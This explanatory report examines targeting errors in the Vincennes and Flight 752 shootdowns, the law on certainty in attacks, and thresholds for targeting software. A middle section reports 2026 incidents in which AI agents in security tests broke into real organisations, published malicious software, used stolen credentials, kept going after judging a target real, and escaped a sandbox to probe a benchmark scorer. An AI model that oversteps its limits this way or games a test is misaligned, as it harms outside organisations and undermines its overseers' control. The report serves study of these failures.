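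These explanations call for different remedies. Better training might help a crew under stress resist seeing what they expect to see, but it would do less about a computer that reassigned a familiar number in the middle of an engagement. Display design was another weakness. The large screens showed each aircraft's position, course and speed but could not show its altitude in real time. To learn whether the airliner was climbing, an operator had to read a figure on a small display, wait, and read it again. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who reviewed the findings, wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed", but he also recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

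Senior officers disagreed about how much the mistakes mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". The chairman thought it unlikely that this one report was decisive. He argued that, even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been unidentified, presumed hostile and flying straight at a ship in combat. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if the computer data had been his only source of information.

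If none of the crew's errors was critical, as the chairman argued, a crew that made none of them might also have shot down the airliner, though he did not draw that conclusion. This is a reason to examine the order to presume every aircraft from Iran hostile, which Crist said he would have corrected.

The equipment slowed the crew down just before the launch. The officer who had to authorise it pressed the wrong buttons several times, and a colleague asked the system to assign a guidance radar more than 20 times before the sequence went through. These delays gave the crew extra seconds to check the altitude, but they used the time trying to launch.

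The Sides, about 18 miles away, had a better view of what was happening. Her radar showed a gradual climb, and men in her combat information centre were talking excitedly about a commercial aircraft. Her captain judged the aircraft no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he concluded it was an airliner but kept his assessment to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes, with Aegis, had a better picture.

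When the first findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that blame had fallen on the operators rather than the controversial Aegis system. This was roughly right about the causes, but it did not lead to punishment. The US Department of Defense concluded that nobody on board had been negligent or culpable, and the chairman held Iran principally responsible because Iranian boats had started the fight and Iran had let an airliner fly into it. The Secretary of Defense instructed Crist to withdraw an administrative censure. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* noted that the document clearing the crew also acknowledged mistakes on the ship.

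### Automation bias and the arithmetic of review

Automation bias can lead a person to act on a wrong output, such as a false alarm, or to overlook a danger because the machine gave no warning. Flight 655 is a poor example of either, since the officers on the Vincennes believed their colleagues over a computer that was right. The captain of the Sides came closer when he gave up a correct judgement because the Vincennes had a better computer, but he was also partly deferring to its crew, who he assumed were reading that computer correctly.

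The F-14 tag is harder to classify. One sailor interpreted a signal on a separate device as coming from an F-14, and another sailor typed the tag into the system. The tag then appeared on a large screen beside positions and speeds from the radar, so an officer who trusted it may have thought that Aegis had produced it.

In an earlier article, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued that autonomous weapons would be free of human weaknesses in targeting, such as excessive trust and the habit of clinging to a first impression. Another legal scholar, Marta Bo (2025), replies in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that armed forces mostly combine people with software, so comparing their error rates misses how mistakes occur. Programmers set the parameters, other workers label the training data, and the software then shapes what the commander chooses.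 Wrong attacks are therefore likely to come from a series of linked errors.

A manual setting, an atmospheric effect, a hasty reading and a typed tag all contributed to the F-14 label, so it would be artificial to call the mistake purely human or purely mechanical. Investigators should still separate the steps, because doing so shows what to fix. Using the tapes from the Vincennes, they could determine which device produced a figure and who had a correct one available, and nobody could have known what to fix without that information.

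Reviewers who defer to the software approve more wrong attacks. Suppose the software wrongly flags 50 civilian vehicles as military. A reviewer who judges every image independently and catches 80% of the errors lets 10 through. A reviewer who tends to defer and catches only 20% lets 40 through. Four times as many civilian vehicles then come under fire, although a person approved every attack in both cases. Both percentages are invented, but they show why having a human reviewer is weak evidence of safety.

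Most reviewers would fall somewhere between the two, judging some flags independently and waving others through when the queue grows. If *q* is the share of flags that a reviewer judges independently, the number of false flags approved is 50 × (0.8 − 0.6*q*). This gives 10 at *q* = 1, 25 at *q* = 0.5 and 40 at *q* = 0. Each additional tenth of the flags that the reviewer waves through adds three wrong approvals. If a commander doubles the number of flags without adding staff, wrong approvals therefore increase both because there are more false flags and because reviewers have less time for each flag.

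A second reviewer, like a second classifier, helps much less if they are not independent of the first. Of the 10 false flags that a careful first reviewer lets through, an equally careful second reviewer who does not know the first decision would catch eight. If the second reviewer knows that a colleague has approved the target, and therefore catches only 20%, they would catch two. Something similar happened on the Vincennes, where three other crew members supported the petty officer's belief that the aircraft was descending, but the chairman noted that it was not clear they had reached that conclusion independently.

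A unit can't tell from approval records whether a reviewer is judging flags carefully. An officer who approves 90% of flags may be judging well, if 90% of the flags are right, or may be approving almost everything out of habit. The unit could find out by adding flags it knows are false to the queue, without letting any of them lead to an attack, and counting how many the reviewer rejects. It would also have to count rejections of genuine targets, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every false flag but also block every genuine target.

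### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

Early on 8 January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq used by American troops, to retaliate for the American drone strike that had killed General Qassem Soleimani five days earlier. Expecting a counterattack, Iran put its air defences on their highest alert and placed mobile missile launchers around Tehran. One launcher, a Russian-made Tor-M1 of the Revolutionary Guard Corps, stood west of the capital. At 06:12 local time Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737 bound for Kyiv, took off from Tehran's Imam Khomeini airport. The launcher's operator fired two missiles at the plane, killing all 176 people on board.

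Iran's investigators traced the disaster to the crew's failure to realign the launcher's direction system with north after moving it 100 metres at 04:54. DW reported that the first factual account, in July 2020, gave the error as 107 degrees. The final report of March 2021 put it at 105 degrees. Either way, an airliner climbing out of the airport to the southeast appeared on the operator's display to be approaching from the southwest, the direction of Iraq, from which he would have expected an American missile to come.

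The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) contains the most detailed outside examination of this account. Canada, which lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, assembled a team of officials with access to classified intelligence. According to their timeline, which draws on Iran's reports, the operator took the aircraft for a hostile target at 06:13:56. At 06:14:19 he tried to notify the coordination centre, which was supposed to verify targets and approve any launch. He received no response and fired 20 seconds later, then again at 06:15:09.

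By that timeline he had 43 seconds between noticing the target and firing at it. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the head of the Guard Corps' aerospace force, had told reporters that the operator had ten seconds to decide. Forty-three seconds is still very little, but it is enough time to check a second piece of evidence, and one may have been available. Missile experts told the Canadian team that the heading error should not have affected how the aircraft's speed or vertical movement appeared. A climbing airliner should still have looked different from an incoming cruise missile. But the team did not know how precisely this launcher displayed altitude, so it could not say how clear the difference would have been.

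Other safeguards may have been weak or missing. Russian identification equipment of this type can be incompatible with civilian aircraft transponders, and the Canadians could not establish whether the launcher had any switched on. A camera on the launcher might have shown the airliner's flashing lights in the dark. Some forces with older systems draw the civilian air lanes on their radar displays by hand. Iran has not said which of these measures its operator had or used.

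The missing message mattered because the coordination centre could have corrected the operator. Janes (2020) pointed out that the centre had cleared the Ukrainian flight and might have recognised the alignment error if the message had arrived. Hajizadeh said that the network might have been clogged or jammed. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming and thought an overloaded system more likely, but it could not confirm that the operator had sent the message.

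Iran's procedures required approval before a launch, so an operator who heard nothing from headquarters should have held fire. But an operator who believes a missile is seconds away may take silence as a sign that headquarters is already under attack. A Patriot crew with poor communications faced a similar choice in Iraq in 2003. Rules for lost communications work only if crews have practised following them while feeling threatened, and Iran has released nothing about how it trained this operator. The Canadians had unconfirmed information that he may have been a trainer on the system.

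The team also doubted that one man's errors could explain the whole event. Four other airliners left the airport between 04:54 and Flight 752's departure. If the launcher was already misaligned and operating, each would have appeared in the wrong place, and the operator's superiors should have noticed that his reports did not match theirs. Iran said the launcher was on standby until 06:07, which would explain why nobody noticed. The team found this hard to believe of a unit on the highest alert. This inference is reasonable, but it rests on what forces normally do and not on records from the launcher, which Iran did not share.

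### The charges and the objections

Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft. When they admitted it, they attributed it to human error, and Hajizadeh blamed "the hasty decision of one person". Iran's final report, as quoted in Ukrinform's *Iran releases final report on Ukrainian plane crash*, also said that the operator had mistakenly identified the plane as hostile. The civil aviation investigators treated the military chain of command as outside their remit, so they did not examine who had trained the crew, placed the launcher or supervised it.

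President Hassan Rouhani promised a special court. Iran at first announced charges against six people, and in June 2020 it said that three were on bail and three in detention. A military prosecutor later announced indictments against ten officials. When the Government of Canada published its findings in June 2021, Iran had not disclosed the officials' identities, what each had allegedly done or the evidence.

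Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, accused senior Iranian officials of hiding behind "a handful of low-ranking scapegoats". The Canadian team listed decisions that no launcher operator could have made. Iran's leaders had attacked the bases expecting retaliation, put launchers on high alert beside an international airport, judged the risk to departing airliners "low" and kept the airspace open without warning any airline. Their one safeguard for flights leaving Tehran was military clearance before take-off, and the armed forces had cleared Flight 752 before they shot it down.

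Canada was preparing to demand reparations from Iran, so it had an interest in placing responsibility high in the chain of command. Tehran preferred to blame a single careless operator. Trudeau's phrase also fits Iran's final report better than the indictments, because without names and ranks outsiders could not tell how far up the charges reached. But Iran's own accounts confirm most of the list of senior decisions, including the alert, the assessment that the risk was low and the open airspace.

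### The moral crumple zone

The technology researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, whereas the blamed operator protects the system and the organisation that built or ran it.

Flight 752 would be a clear case if the operator had little control over what went wrong and took blame that belonged to others. There is good evidence of misplaced blame, since official statements concentrated on his decisions and the aviation investigators left out the military's planning and command. There is less evidence that he had little control. According to Iran, he or his crew failed to align the launcher, and he then judged the target hostile, fired without the approval he needed, and fired again. The Canadians, who had strong reason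 to look for evidence against his superiors, found nothing to contradict the claim that he lacked authorisation.

Operators are sometimes at fault, and treating every accused operator as a scapegoat is no better than always blaming the operator. One useful test is whether a competent, properly trained person in the same position, with the same information, would probably have done the same thing. If so, the main fault lies with whoever arranged the situation. If not, the operator bears a real share of the blame. The Canadian team observed that a communications failure should have affected other launcher crews too, yet only this crew is known to have fired on an airliner that morning. That counts against the operator, though the other crews may not have been facing the same false picture.

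The test also has mixed results for the Vincennes. The captain of the Sides reached the right conclusion about the same aircraft, but nobody was shouting at him that it was diving, and his ship was not in the gunfight. The air-defence adviser on the Vincennes is easier to judge, because a competent officer in his position could have looked down at the console. Crist criticised him for not doing so. Nobody became a crumple zone in the full sense, because the inquiry assigned the errors to named positions and then cleared the people who held them. The Navy protected both the crew and the system, and blamed Iran.

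An operator can be fully to blame for firing without permission while a general is also fully to blame for placing a nervous crew beside an open airport. Both governments' accounts, however, tend to assume that more blame for the operator means less for everyone else. Punishing the operator becomes unjust when the punishment is harsher than his actions deserve, or when it is used as a reason not to investigate the general.

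Deciding between those possibilities requires evidence of what the operator could see. The American investigators knew from the tapes that the console had shown the correct altitude to the man who reported the wrong one. The Tor-M1's recorders might settle the same question for Flight 752, but Iran did not give the Canadian team access to them.

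## Software agents that mistake a live system for a test

The launcher operator near Tehran and the officers on the Vincennes knew they were in a real confrontation but misidentified one aircraft. In an error about the setting, a person or program may identify every object correctly but be wrong about whether the situation is real. For example, an air-defence crew might be practising against simulated aircraft, with orders to fire at anything large that approaches from the west. A technician reconnects the live radar and missiles without telling them, and the next aircraft is a real airliner. The crew may read its size, height and course correctly and still shoot it down, because they think the aircraft and the missile are simulated.

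A better sensor would not help an agent that mistakes a live system for a test, because a sharp image of a real aircraft looks much like a good simulation. The agent also has no reason to check who is on board, because it treats the aircraft as simulated.

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had apparently mistaken live systems for tests. An AI agent is a program, in these cases built on a language model, that works through a task in many steps without a person approving each one. During security tests, agents broke into the computer systems of real organisations. Nobody died, but the cases are useful because some of the agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked. That reasoning is the best evidence for the companies' claims about what a model "believed", although it may not fully explain what the model did.

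### Anthropic's three incidents

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can attack computers. In a capture-the-flag exercise, testers hide a piece of text, the flag, on a machine in a simulated network and instruct the model to break in and find it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used such tests from a contractor called Irregular.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic had told the models in their prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were online. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, and said that neither company had noticed the connection until Anthropic began reviewing its records in late July. It checked 141,006 test runs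 and found six in which a model had attacked a real organisation. The earliest incidents dated from April.

| Model | Harm outside the test | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs, one organisation) | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the organisation's data | Its reasoning identified the system as real in all four runs, but it continued |
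| Mythos 5 (one run) | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security company's stolen credentials to go further into its network | Its reasoning considered that the internet might be real, then rejected the idea |
| Internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application | Its reasoning concluded that the target was real, and it stopped |

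The Mythos 5 run is the clearest case of a model mistaking a live system for a test. Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the software would be wrong if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the organisations that certified its connections and partly because the machines gave the year as 2026. The organisations were real and the year was correct. A model trained on older data might find both unfamiliar even on a real network, so neither was good evidence of a simulation. When other companies' automated scanners installed the software, the model treated them as part of the exercise.

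Opus 4.7 is harder to classify. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the company was real but must be part of the exercise. Its remaining mistake was about whether it had permission to attack. Telling it which systems were off limits might have stopped those attacks, while telling it the truth about the internet connection might not have.

Anthropic said that many factors had contributed and that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to one of alignment, the effort to make models act as their developers intend. But it also criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone to publish the software, regardless of whether the model took its environment to be real or a test. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later search brought the count to four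 incidents, all in evaluations that the same contractor had built.

### OpenAI, Meta and Google

The same contractor's tests produced similar incidents at three other companies. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that its models had also been told, falsely, that they had no internet access. The fictional target in one test happened to share its name with a real website, which a model attacked and then operated with credentials it had found. Irregular identified no effects beyond that site's data. OpenAI attributed the incident to a misconfigured test environment.

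Meta disclosed much less. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), it blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving a model internet access and acknowledged that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service. Meta did not say what it had told the model. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed person who said the model had also changed that company's internal systems. The main evidence that the model mistook a live system for a test comes from Irregular, which told NPR, in a broadcast carried by WUWM (2026), that the incident was of the same nature as Anthropic's.

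On 18 September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a security test in May. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that the model mistook the websites for part of the test and that it stopped in all three instances. Google reported no damage and said that it had made sure the companies knew, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). In its published comments, Google did not say whether the prompt had ruled out internet access.

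Google called the episode "mistaken identity" and said it had not disclosed the breaches earlier because it did not regard them as misalignment, according to reports by The Verge and the Journal summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026). The term fits the breach in which a real company had the same name as the fictional target, but it fits the other two less well, because there searches for the fictional name led the model to other companies' systems, as Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports from the Journal's account.

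Adkins also said that the model had "acted appropriately". It was right to stop, but it had already entered three companies' systems. Google had known about the breaches since July. Sydney Von Arx, head of the AI safety organisation Nightingale Collective, criticised Google for disclosing them late and for ruling out a more serious problem too quickly, according to RMF24's *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów*.

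### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, also began in a security test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment and attacked the company while trying to cheat on a benchmark. METR, an independent research group that investigated the attack, reported in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. Neither explanation requires that the agents mistook Hugging Face for a simulation.

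One way to separate the two kinds of case is to ask whether an accurate description of the agent's surroundings would have removed its reason to attack. For Mythos 5 it probably would have, since the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the software on the real internet would be wrong. An agent seeking information about a scorer still has a reason to attack after learning that the computers holding that information are real. A warning label might therefore have prevented several of the Irregular incidents, but it would do little to prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

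In some cases, agents are correctly told that they have internet access but not fully told what they may do with it. In late July the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. It told them which simulated networks they could attack and named several systems they could not, but it did not explain how they were allowed to use the internet. The institute found 19 events in which agents exceeded the limits of the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model.

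### Who had to make the description true

Irregular, the contractor, built the environment, and Anthropic supplied the prompt that said there was no internet access. Each could have discovered that the prompt was false. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular acknowledged that the environment had internet access by mistake and that its staff, through "human oversight", had chosen a fictional company name that matched a real domain. Irregular usually checks such names, but this domain was not widely known. A domain ending such as ".example", which internet standards reserve so that no company can register it, would have avoided the problem but made the test look less realistic.

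Irregular also pointed out that its instructions gave the internal addresses where models should find the target and did not direct them elsewhere. Anthropic said that its prompt placed no limits on where to look. Both can be true, because giving a target's address does not forbid searching elsewhere. Irregular's claim that the problem came from a single test scenario is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's account, which describes a different scenario in each of its three incidents. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that security experts thought Irregular's post left key questions unanswered, and that it did not give the total number of incidents.

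The contractor was better placed to inspect the machines, but the AI companies still had a duty to check them. To measure what the models could do, Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it uses on released models, and it said those safeguards would have blocked the attacks. Isolation was therefore the main protection for outsiders. A company that removes one protection and relies on another should verify the second itself, or at least require proof that someone has. In a letter after the Meta incident, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure.

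Testing the connection before the first run would have been more reliable than reading transcripts afterwards, because the connection was open whether or not a model used it, and a single check could have found it. Irregular said incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are a rate of about one in 23,500. At that rate, 10,000 independent runs would have about a 35% chance of including at least one attack on a real organisation. Someone reading a sample of the transcripts would probably miss it, especially since every transcript in such a test is full of attacks.

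The testers also had little time. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations. The companies have not published their agreement, so outsiders cannot tell who, if anyone, had agreed to confirm the isolation.

### When an agent should stop

Testers deliberately put realistic details into simulations, so an agent cannot treat every such detail as a sign that its target is real. A convincing company website is weak evidence either way. Anthropic's research model stopped because of a cloud account that had no connection to the exercise. Such an account is stronger evidence that the target is real, because testers would have less reason to create one.

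How much evidence an agent needs before stopping depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the target is real, *H* the harm of attacking a real target and *C* the loss from abandoning a legitimate test. Stopping is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. If attacking a real company is 1,000 times as bad as losing a test run, the agent should stop once *p* exceeds about 0.1%. That ratio is invented, but even if it were much lower, the agent should stop well before it was sure the target was real.

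Testers could reasonably object that a model this cautious would abandon many legitimate tests, leading them to underestimate what a criminal could do with it. Instead of abandoning a test, an agent can pause and ask a person whether a system is part of the exercise. This takes some time, but if someone is available to answer, it wastes much less than a lost run would. Asking also works when the agent is unsure whether it has permission, as Opus 4.7 should have been.

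A list of permitted systems would reduce the need to ask. Anthropic thinks clear limits in the prompt would probably have kept its models off the internet. The British tests cast doubt on this, because agents there exceeded their limits despite having a partial list. Only the newest of the three Claude models stopped, which is only weak evidence that newer models handle the problem better. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison, and the model had scanned thousands of outside targets before it stopped.

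### The legal position

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is poorly suited to these incidents. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must be ready to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the current law for a charge. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon Law, argued that after several incidents a company can no longer claim not to know what its agents can do. This argument is stronger for future cases than for Anthropic's and Google's, which happened before either company knew of the faulty setup.

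Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the Hugging Face attack would read like a criminal indictment if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". The same substitution gives a different result when an agent mistakes a live system for a test. An employee whose manager had assured her that a network was simulated would have a good defence, at least until she realised it was real. If she carried on after that, as Opus 4.7 did, her defence would be much weaker.

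The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could act without relying on the hacking law. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, rejects the idea that agents "break loose" and suggests that the developers who instruct them would be liable for harm, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. He also suggested that the commission could use its powers over companies that fail to disclose data breaches. His description of agents as tools carrying out instructions only partly fits the Irregular cases, because the developers did instruct their models to attack, but the intended target was fictional.

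The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating the AI industry, including Anthropic, OpenAI and METR. On 14 October it demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents and safeguards, and on 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By 4 November it had announced no formal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). A federal task force that Ferguson co-chairs has ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately.

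## How certain an attacker must be

Soldiers often have to decide whether to attack when the evidence about the target is ambiguous. A lorry parked behind the front may be carrying shells or flour, and the officer watching it on a screen may have no way to look inside. Additional Protocol I contains rules for such cases, but none of them specifies how certain an attacker must be.

### The rules on doubt

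Article 50(1) requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Article 52(3) sets a similar rule for objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as houses, places of worship and schools like the one in Minab. If there is doubt about whether the enemy is using such an object for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

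Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at the US military academy at West Point, write in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the drafters of these articles deliberately said a person whose status is in doubt shall be "considered" a civilian, not "presumed" to be one. The drafters had used "presumed" for captured fighters who claim to be prisoners of war, whose status a tribunal can settle later, and several delegations wanted a rule that an ordinary soldier could understand. Article 52(3) does use "presumed", but it does not cover vehicles, for example, because armies and civilians both use them, so an attacker who must consider a driver a civilian need not presume that the car is civilian too.

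Article 57 requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective. An officer must first try to resolve her doubt, then hold fire if too much remains. She can breach the duty to verify even if the target turns out to be lawful, for example if she shells a house without looking at a recent image on her desk and the house happens to contain ammunition.

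At the conference that adopted the protocol, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically carry out these duties. Sari (2026) rejects that limit in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* and finds that most states now do too. Under the British manual, the duties extend from commanders-in-chief to "single soldiers opening fire on their own initiative" and apply to anyone with any discretion in carrying out the attack. The officer with thirty seconds to approve each target has that discretion because she can refuse, though that doesn't settle how much she can verify in the time.

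### What is feasible

When they joined the protocol, several states defined feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Military considerations include the danger to soldiers who go closer to look and other urgent uses for the same drone. An early draft would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified the target correctly. Britain called that unrealistic, and the conference instead required them to do what was feasible. A commander who checks properly and is still deceived has therefore not breached the duty.

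Sari divides verification into four parts. For a warehouse that an army once used for ammunition, the staff would gather information about the building, judge whether that information was recent and reliable, decide whether the facts made the warehouse a military objective, and confirm that the building they were about to hit was the one they had studied. The Danish and Norwegian manuals require staff to keep reassessing a target until the attack, even after it has been approved and put on a target list.

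What is feasible also depends on what a state has chosen to pay for. In early 2025 leaders at US Central Command warned that cutting its 16-person civilian-protection staff would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification", according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gutted the programme anyway. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that attributed half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification.

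Fewer checks are feasible for an officer when the analysts she would have consulted have lost their jobs. If the law considered only what was feasible for her, a government could reduce its duties by cutting staff. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for an international war crimes prosecutor concluded that a commander must also set up an effective system for gathering intelligence. Some scholars go further and argue that states must develop whatever capacity their resources allow.

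### Honest, reasonable or nearly certain

Suppose a soldier believes that any man with a telephone near the front is directing artillery, and he kills one who was calling his wife. If the law requires only an honest belief, the soldier has not broken the rule against attacking civilians, however foolish his belief was. If the belief must also be reasonable, he has broken it, unless he had other evidence. If the law sets a fixed level of certainty, whether he broke the rule depends only on whether the evidence reached that level.

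The legal scholar Marko Milanovic discussed the difference between honest and reasonable mistakes in January 2020, after Iran shot down Flight 752. Which standard applies matters less if courts take the duty to verify seriously, because a soldier with an unreasonable belief has usually skipped a check he could have made. But failing to check is a lesser charge than attacking civilians. International judges have tended to require that a mistake be reasonable. In the case of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader, the appeals chamber asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed that the enemy was using the object for military action.

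Sari documents that national manuals disagree about how certain an attacker must be. The commentary in the table comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict.

| Source | What it requires of an attacker |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary | Seek more information even if there is only "slight doubt" |
| Britain | Give the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial" |
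| Norway | Attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful |
| France and Spain | Have "reasonable certainty" |
| United States | Have an honest and genuine belief in good faith, not "mere speculation" |

Only Norway's wording translates directly into a number. An officer who thinks there is a 60% chance that the men in a car are fighters would meet Norway's standard but could hardly claim "reasonable certainty". Many lawyers reject the "slight doubt" standard as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete.

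Until July 2023, the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* said that customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined, contains no presumption of civilian status. It warned that such a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and encourage fighters to hide among civilians. Under the revised text, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. A commander who has taken feasible precautions and acts in good faith can still attack despite some doubt.

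Michael Meier, a senior legal adviser to the US Army, welcomed the revision in another Articles of War post, arguing that it corrected a misstatement of the law and described what American forces already did. Nasu and Watts objected that the new presumption goes further than the protocol, because it applies even when nobody has any doubt, and that it might make soldiers hesitate. The Department of Defense insisted that commanders could still act quickly on good-faith assessments.

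Meier was right that the old guidance needed clarifying. An Army field manual required soldiers to treat people and objects as civilian when their status was in doubt, while an Army legal deskbook, as Lawfare pointed out, stated that the United States did not apply this presumption to objects. But the revision changed the default assumption more than the amount of evidence required. The American test is still worded in terms of honest belief, although the ban on "mere speculation" brings it closer to a test of reasonable belief. Under the revised manual, a commander cannot treat a man as a fighter merely because he is of military age, and the soldier's theory about telephones would be inadequate for the same reason.

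### Weighing the two mistakes

Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed level of certainty. He argues that the level should depend on the military advantage of an attack and the risk posed by misidentification. He finds the same intuition in earlier work, including that of the legal scholar Adil Haque.

A short calculation shows how the two considerations combine. Let *p* be the probability that the target is lawful, *B* the gain from a right attack and *H* the cost of a wrong one, both compared with holding fire. An attack gains *B* with probability *p* and costs *H* with probability 1 − *p*. It is worthwhile only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which is the same as

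*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

If a wrong attack is nine times as bad as a right one is good, the attacker needs to be more than 90% sure. If it is 99 times as bad, she needs 99%. "More likely than not" is the right test only if *H* equals *B*, that is, if killing a civilian by mistake is no worse than letting a lawful target go. (Norway's manual also weighs the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking, so its standard is less crude than that.)

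The formula leaves out the option of waiting. Let *H* be 90 and *B* be 10, and suppose *p*, the chance that the target is lawful, is 95%. An immediate attack is then worth 5 on average. If ten more minutes of watching would settle the question but the target has a 30% chance of escaping in that time, waiting is worth 6.65 on average. Attacking at once is better only when *p* exceeds about 97%. An officer can therefore be sure enough to attack and still have good reason to verify further.

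The formula also cannot replace the law. If *B* is nine times *H*, the required certainty drops to 10%, and an attacker could justify killing someone who is probably a civilian, which Article 50(1) rules out. It is therefore safer to use the formula only as a reason to demand more certainty than the legal minimum.

### Scores, thresholds and who chooses them

A targeting program's score can stand in for *p* only if the developers have calibrated it to match how often the program is right. The experimental US Air Force program's scores did not match its accuracy on unfamiliar images, and anyone who relied on them to meet a 90% standard would have attacked three wrong targets for every right one. Attacking at that rate makes sense only if the harm of a wrong attack is less than a third of the benefit of a right one.

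The share of vehicles that are military also matters. In the hypothetical district with 10,000 vehicles, only 80% of flags were correct even at the strictest threshold, so a flag alone could not meet a 90% standard. An independent second check as accurate as the original classifier would keep 38 of the 40 military vehicles and would let through, on average, one civilian vehicle in every two searches. About 99% of the vehicles that passed both checks would be military.

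Whoever sets the threshold decides how to weigh mistaken attacks against missed targets. If the scores are calibrated and nobody checks further, a threshold *t* implies that a wrong attack is *t*/(1 − *t*) times as bad as a right one is good. At 0.80 the ratio is 4, and at 0.95 it is 19. An engineer might choose 0.80 because it gave the best overall accuracy in tests, without thinking about civilians. But the commander who uses the program has a legal duty to verify targets, and she cannot judge whether its output is good enough unless she knows what the threshold means in her area.

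Critics of this approach doubt that anyone can fix the weights in advance. Destroying a launcher matters much more if it is about to fire on a city than if it has run out of missiles, and the harm from a mistake depends on how many people are inside the vehicle. According to Sari, the ICRC holds that judging a target's status involves context and values that no quantitative formula can capture.

This is a good argument against using one threshold everywhere for days at a time. It is a weaker argument against stating the weights given to right and wrong attacks, since any program with a threshold already contains them. If a commander knows that her program is set to count a wrong attack as only four times as bad as a right one is good, she can reject that ratio, set stricter thresholds near towns, or require a person to look again.

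### When the weapon selects the target

An operator who chooses a particular building can verify it before launch. But if she sends an autonomous weapon to search a valley for rocket launchers, she can verify only that rocket launchers are lawful targets, not whether the object it finds an hour later will be a launcher or a lorry. Sari argues that Article 57 concerns that particular object, because it refers to "the objectives to be attacked" and because international courts have assessed targets case by case. If he is right, nobody can complete the verification at launch, and the weapon has to complete it after finding the object.

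People can make most of the targeting decision in advance, leaving little to the weapon. Israel's Harpy drone circles over an area and compares the radar signals it detects with a library of known air-defence systems. It dives at a match and breaks off the attack if the radar goes silent. People have already decided that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, and the Harpy recognises them by the signal that defines the category.

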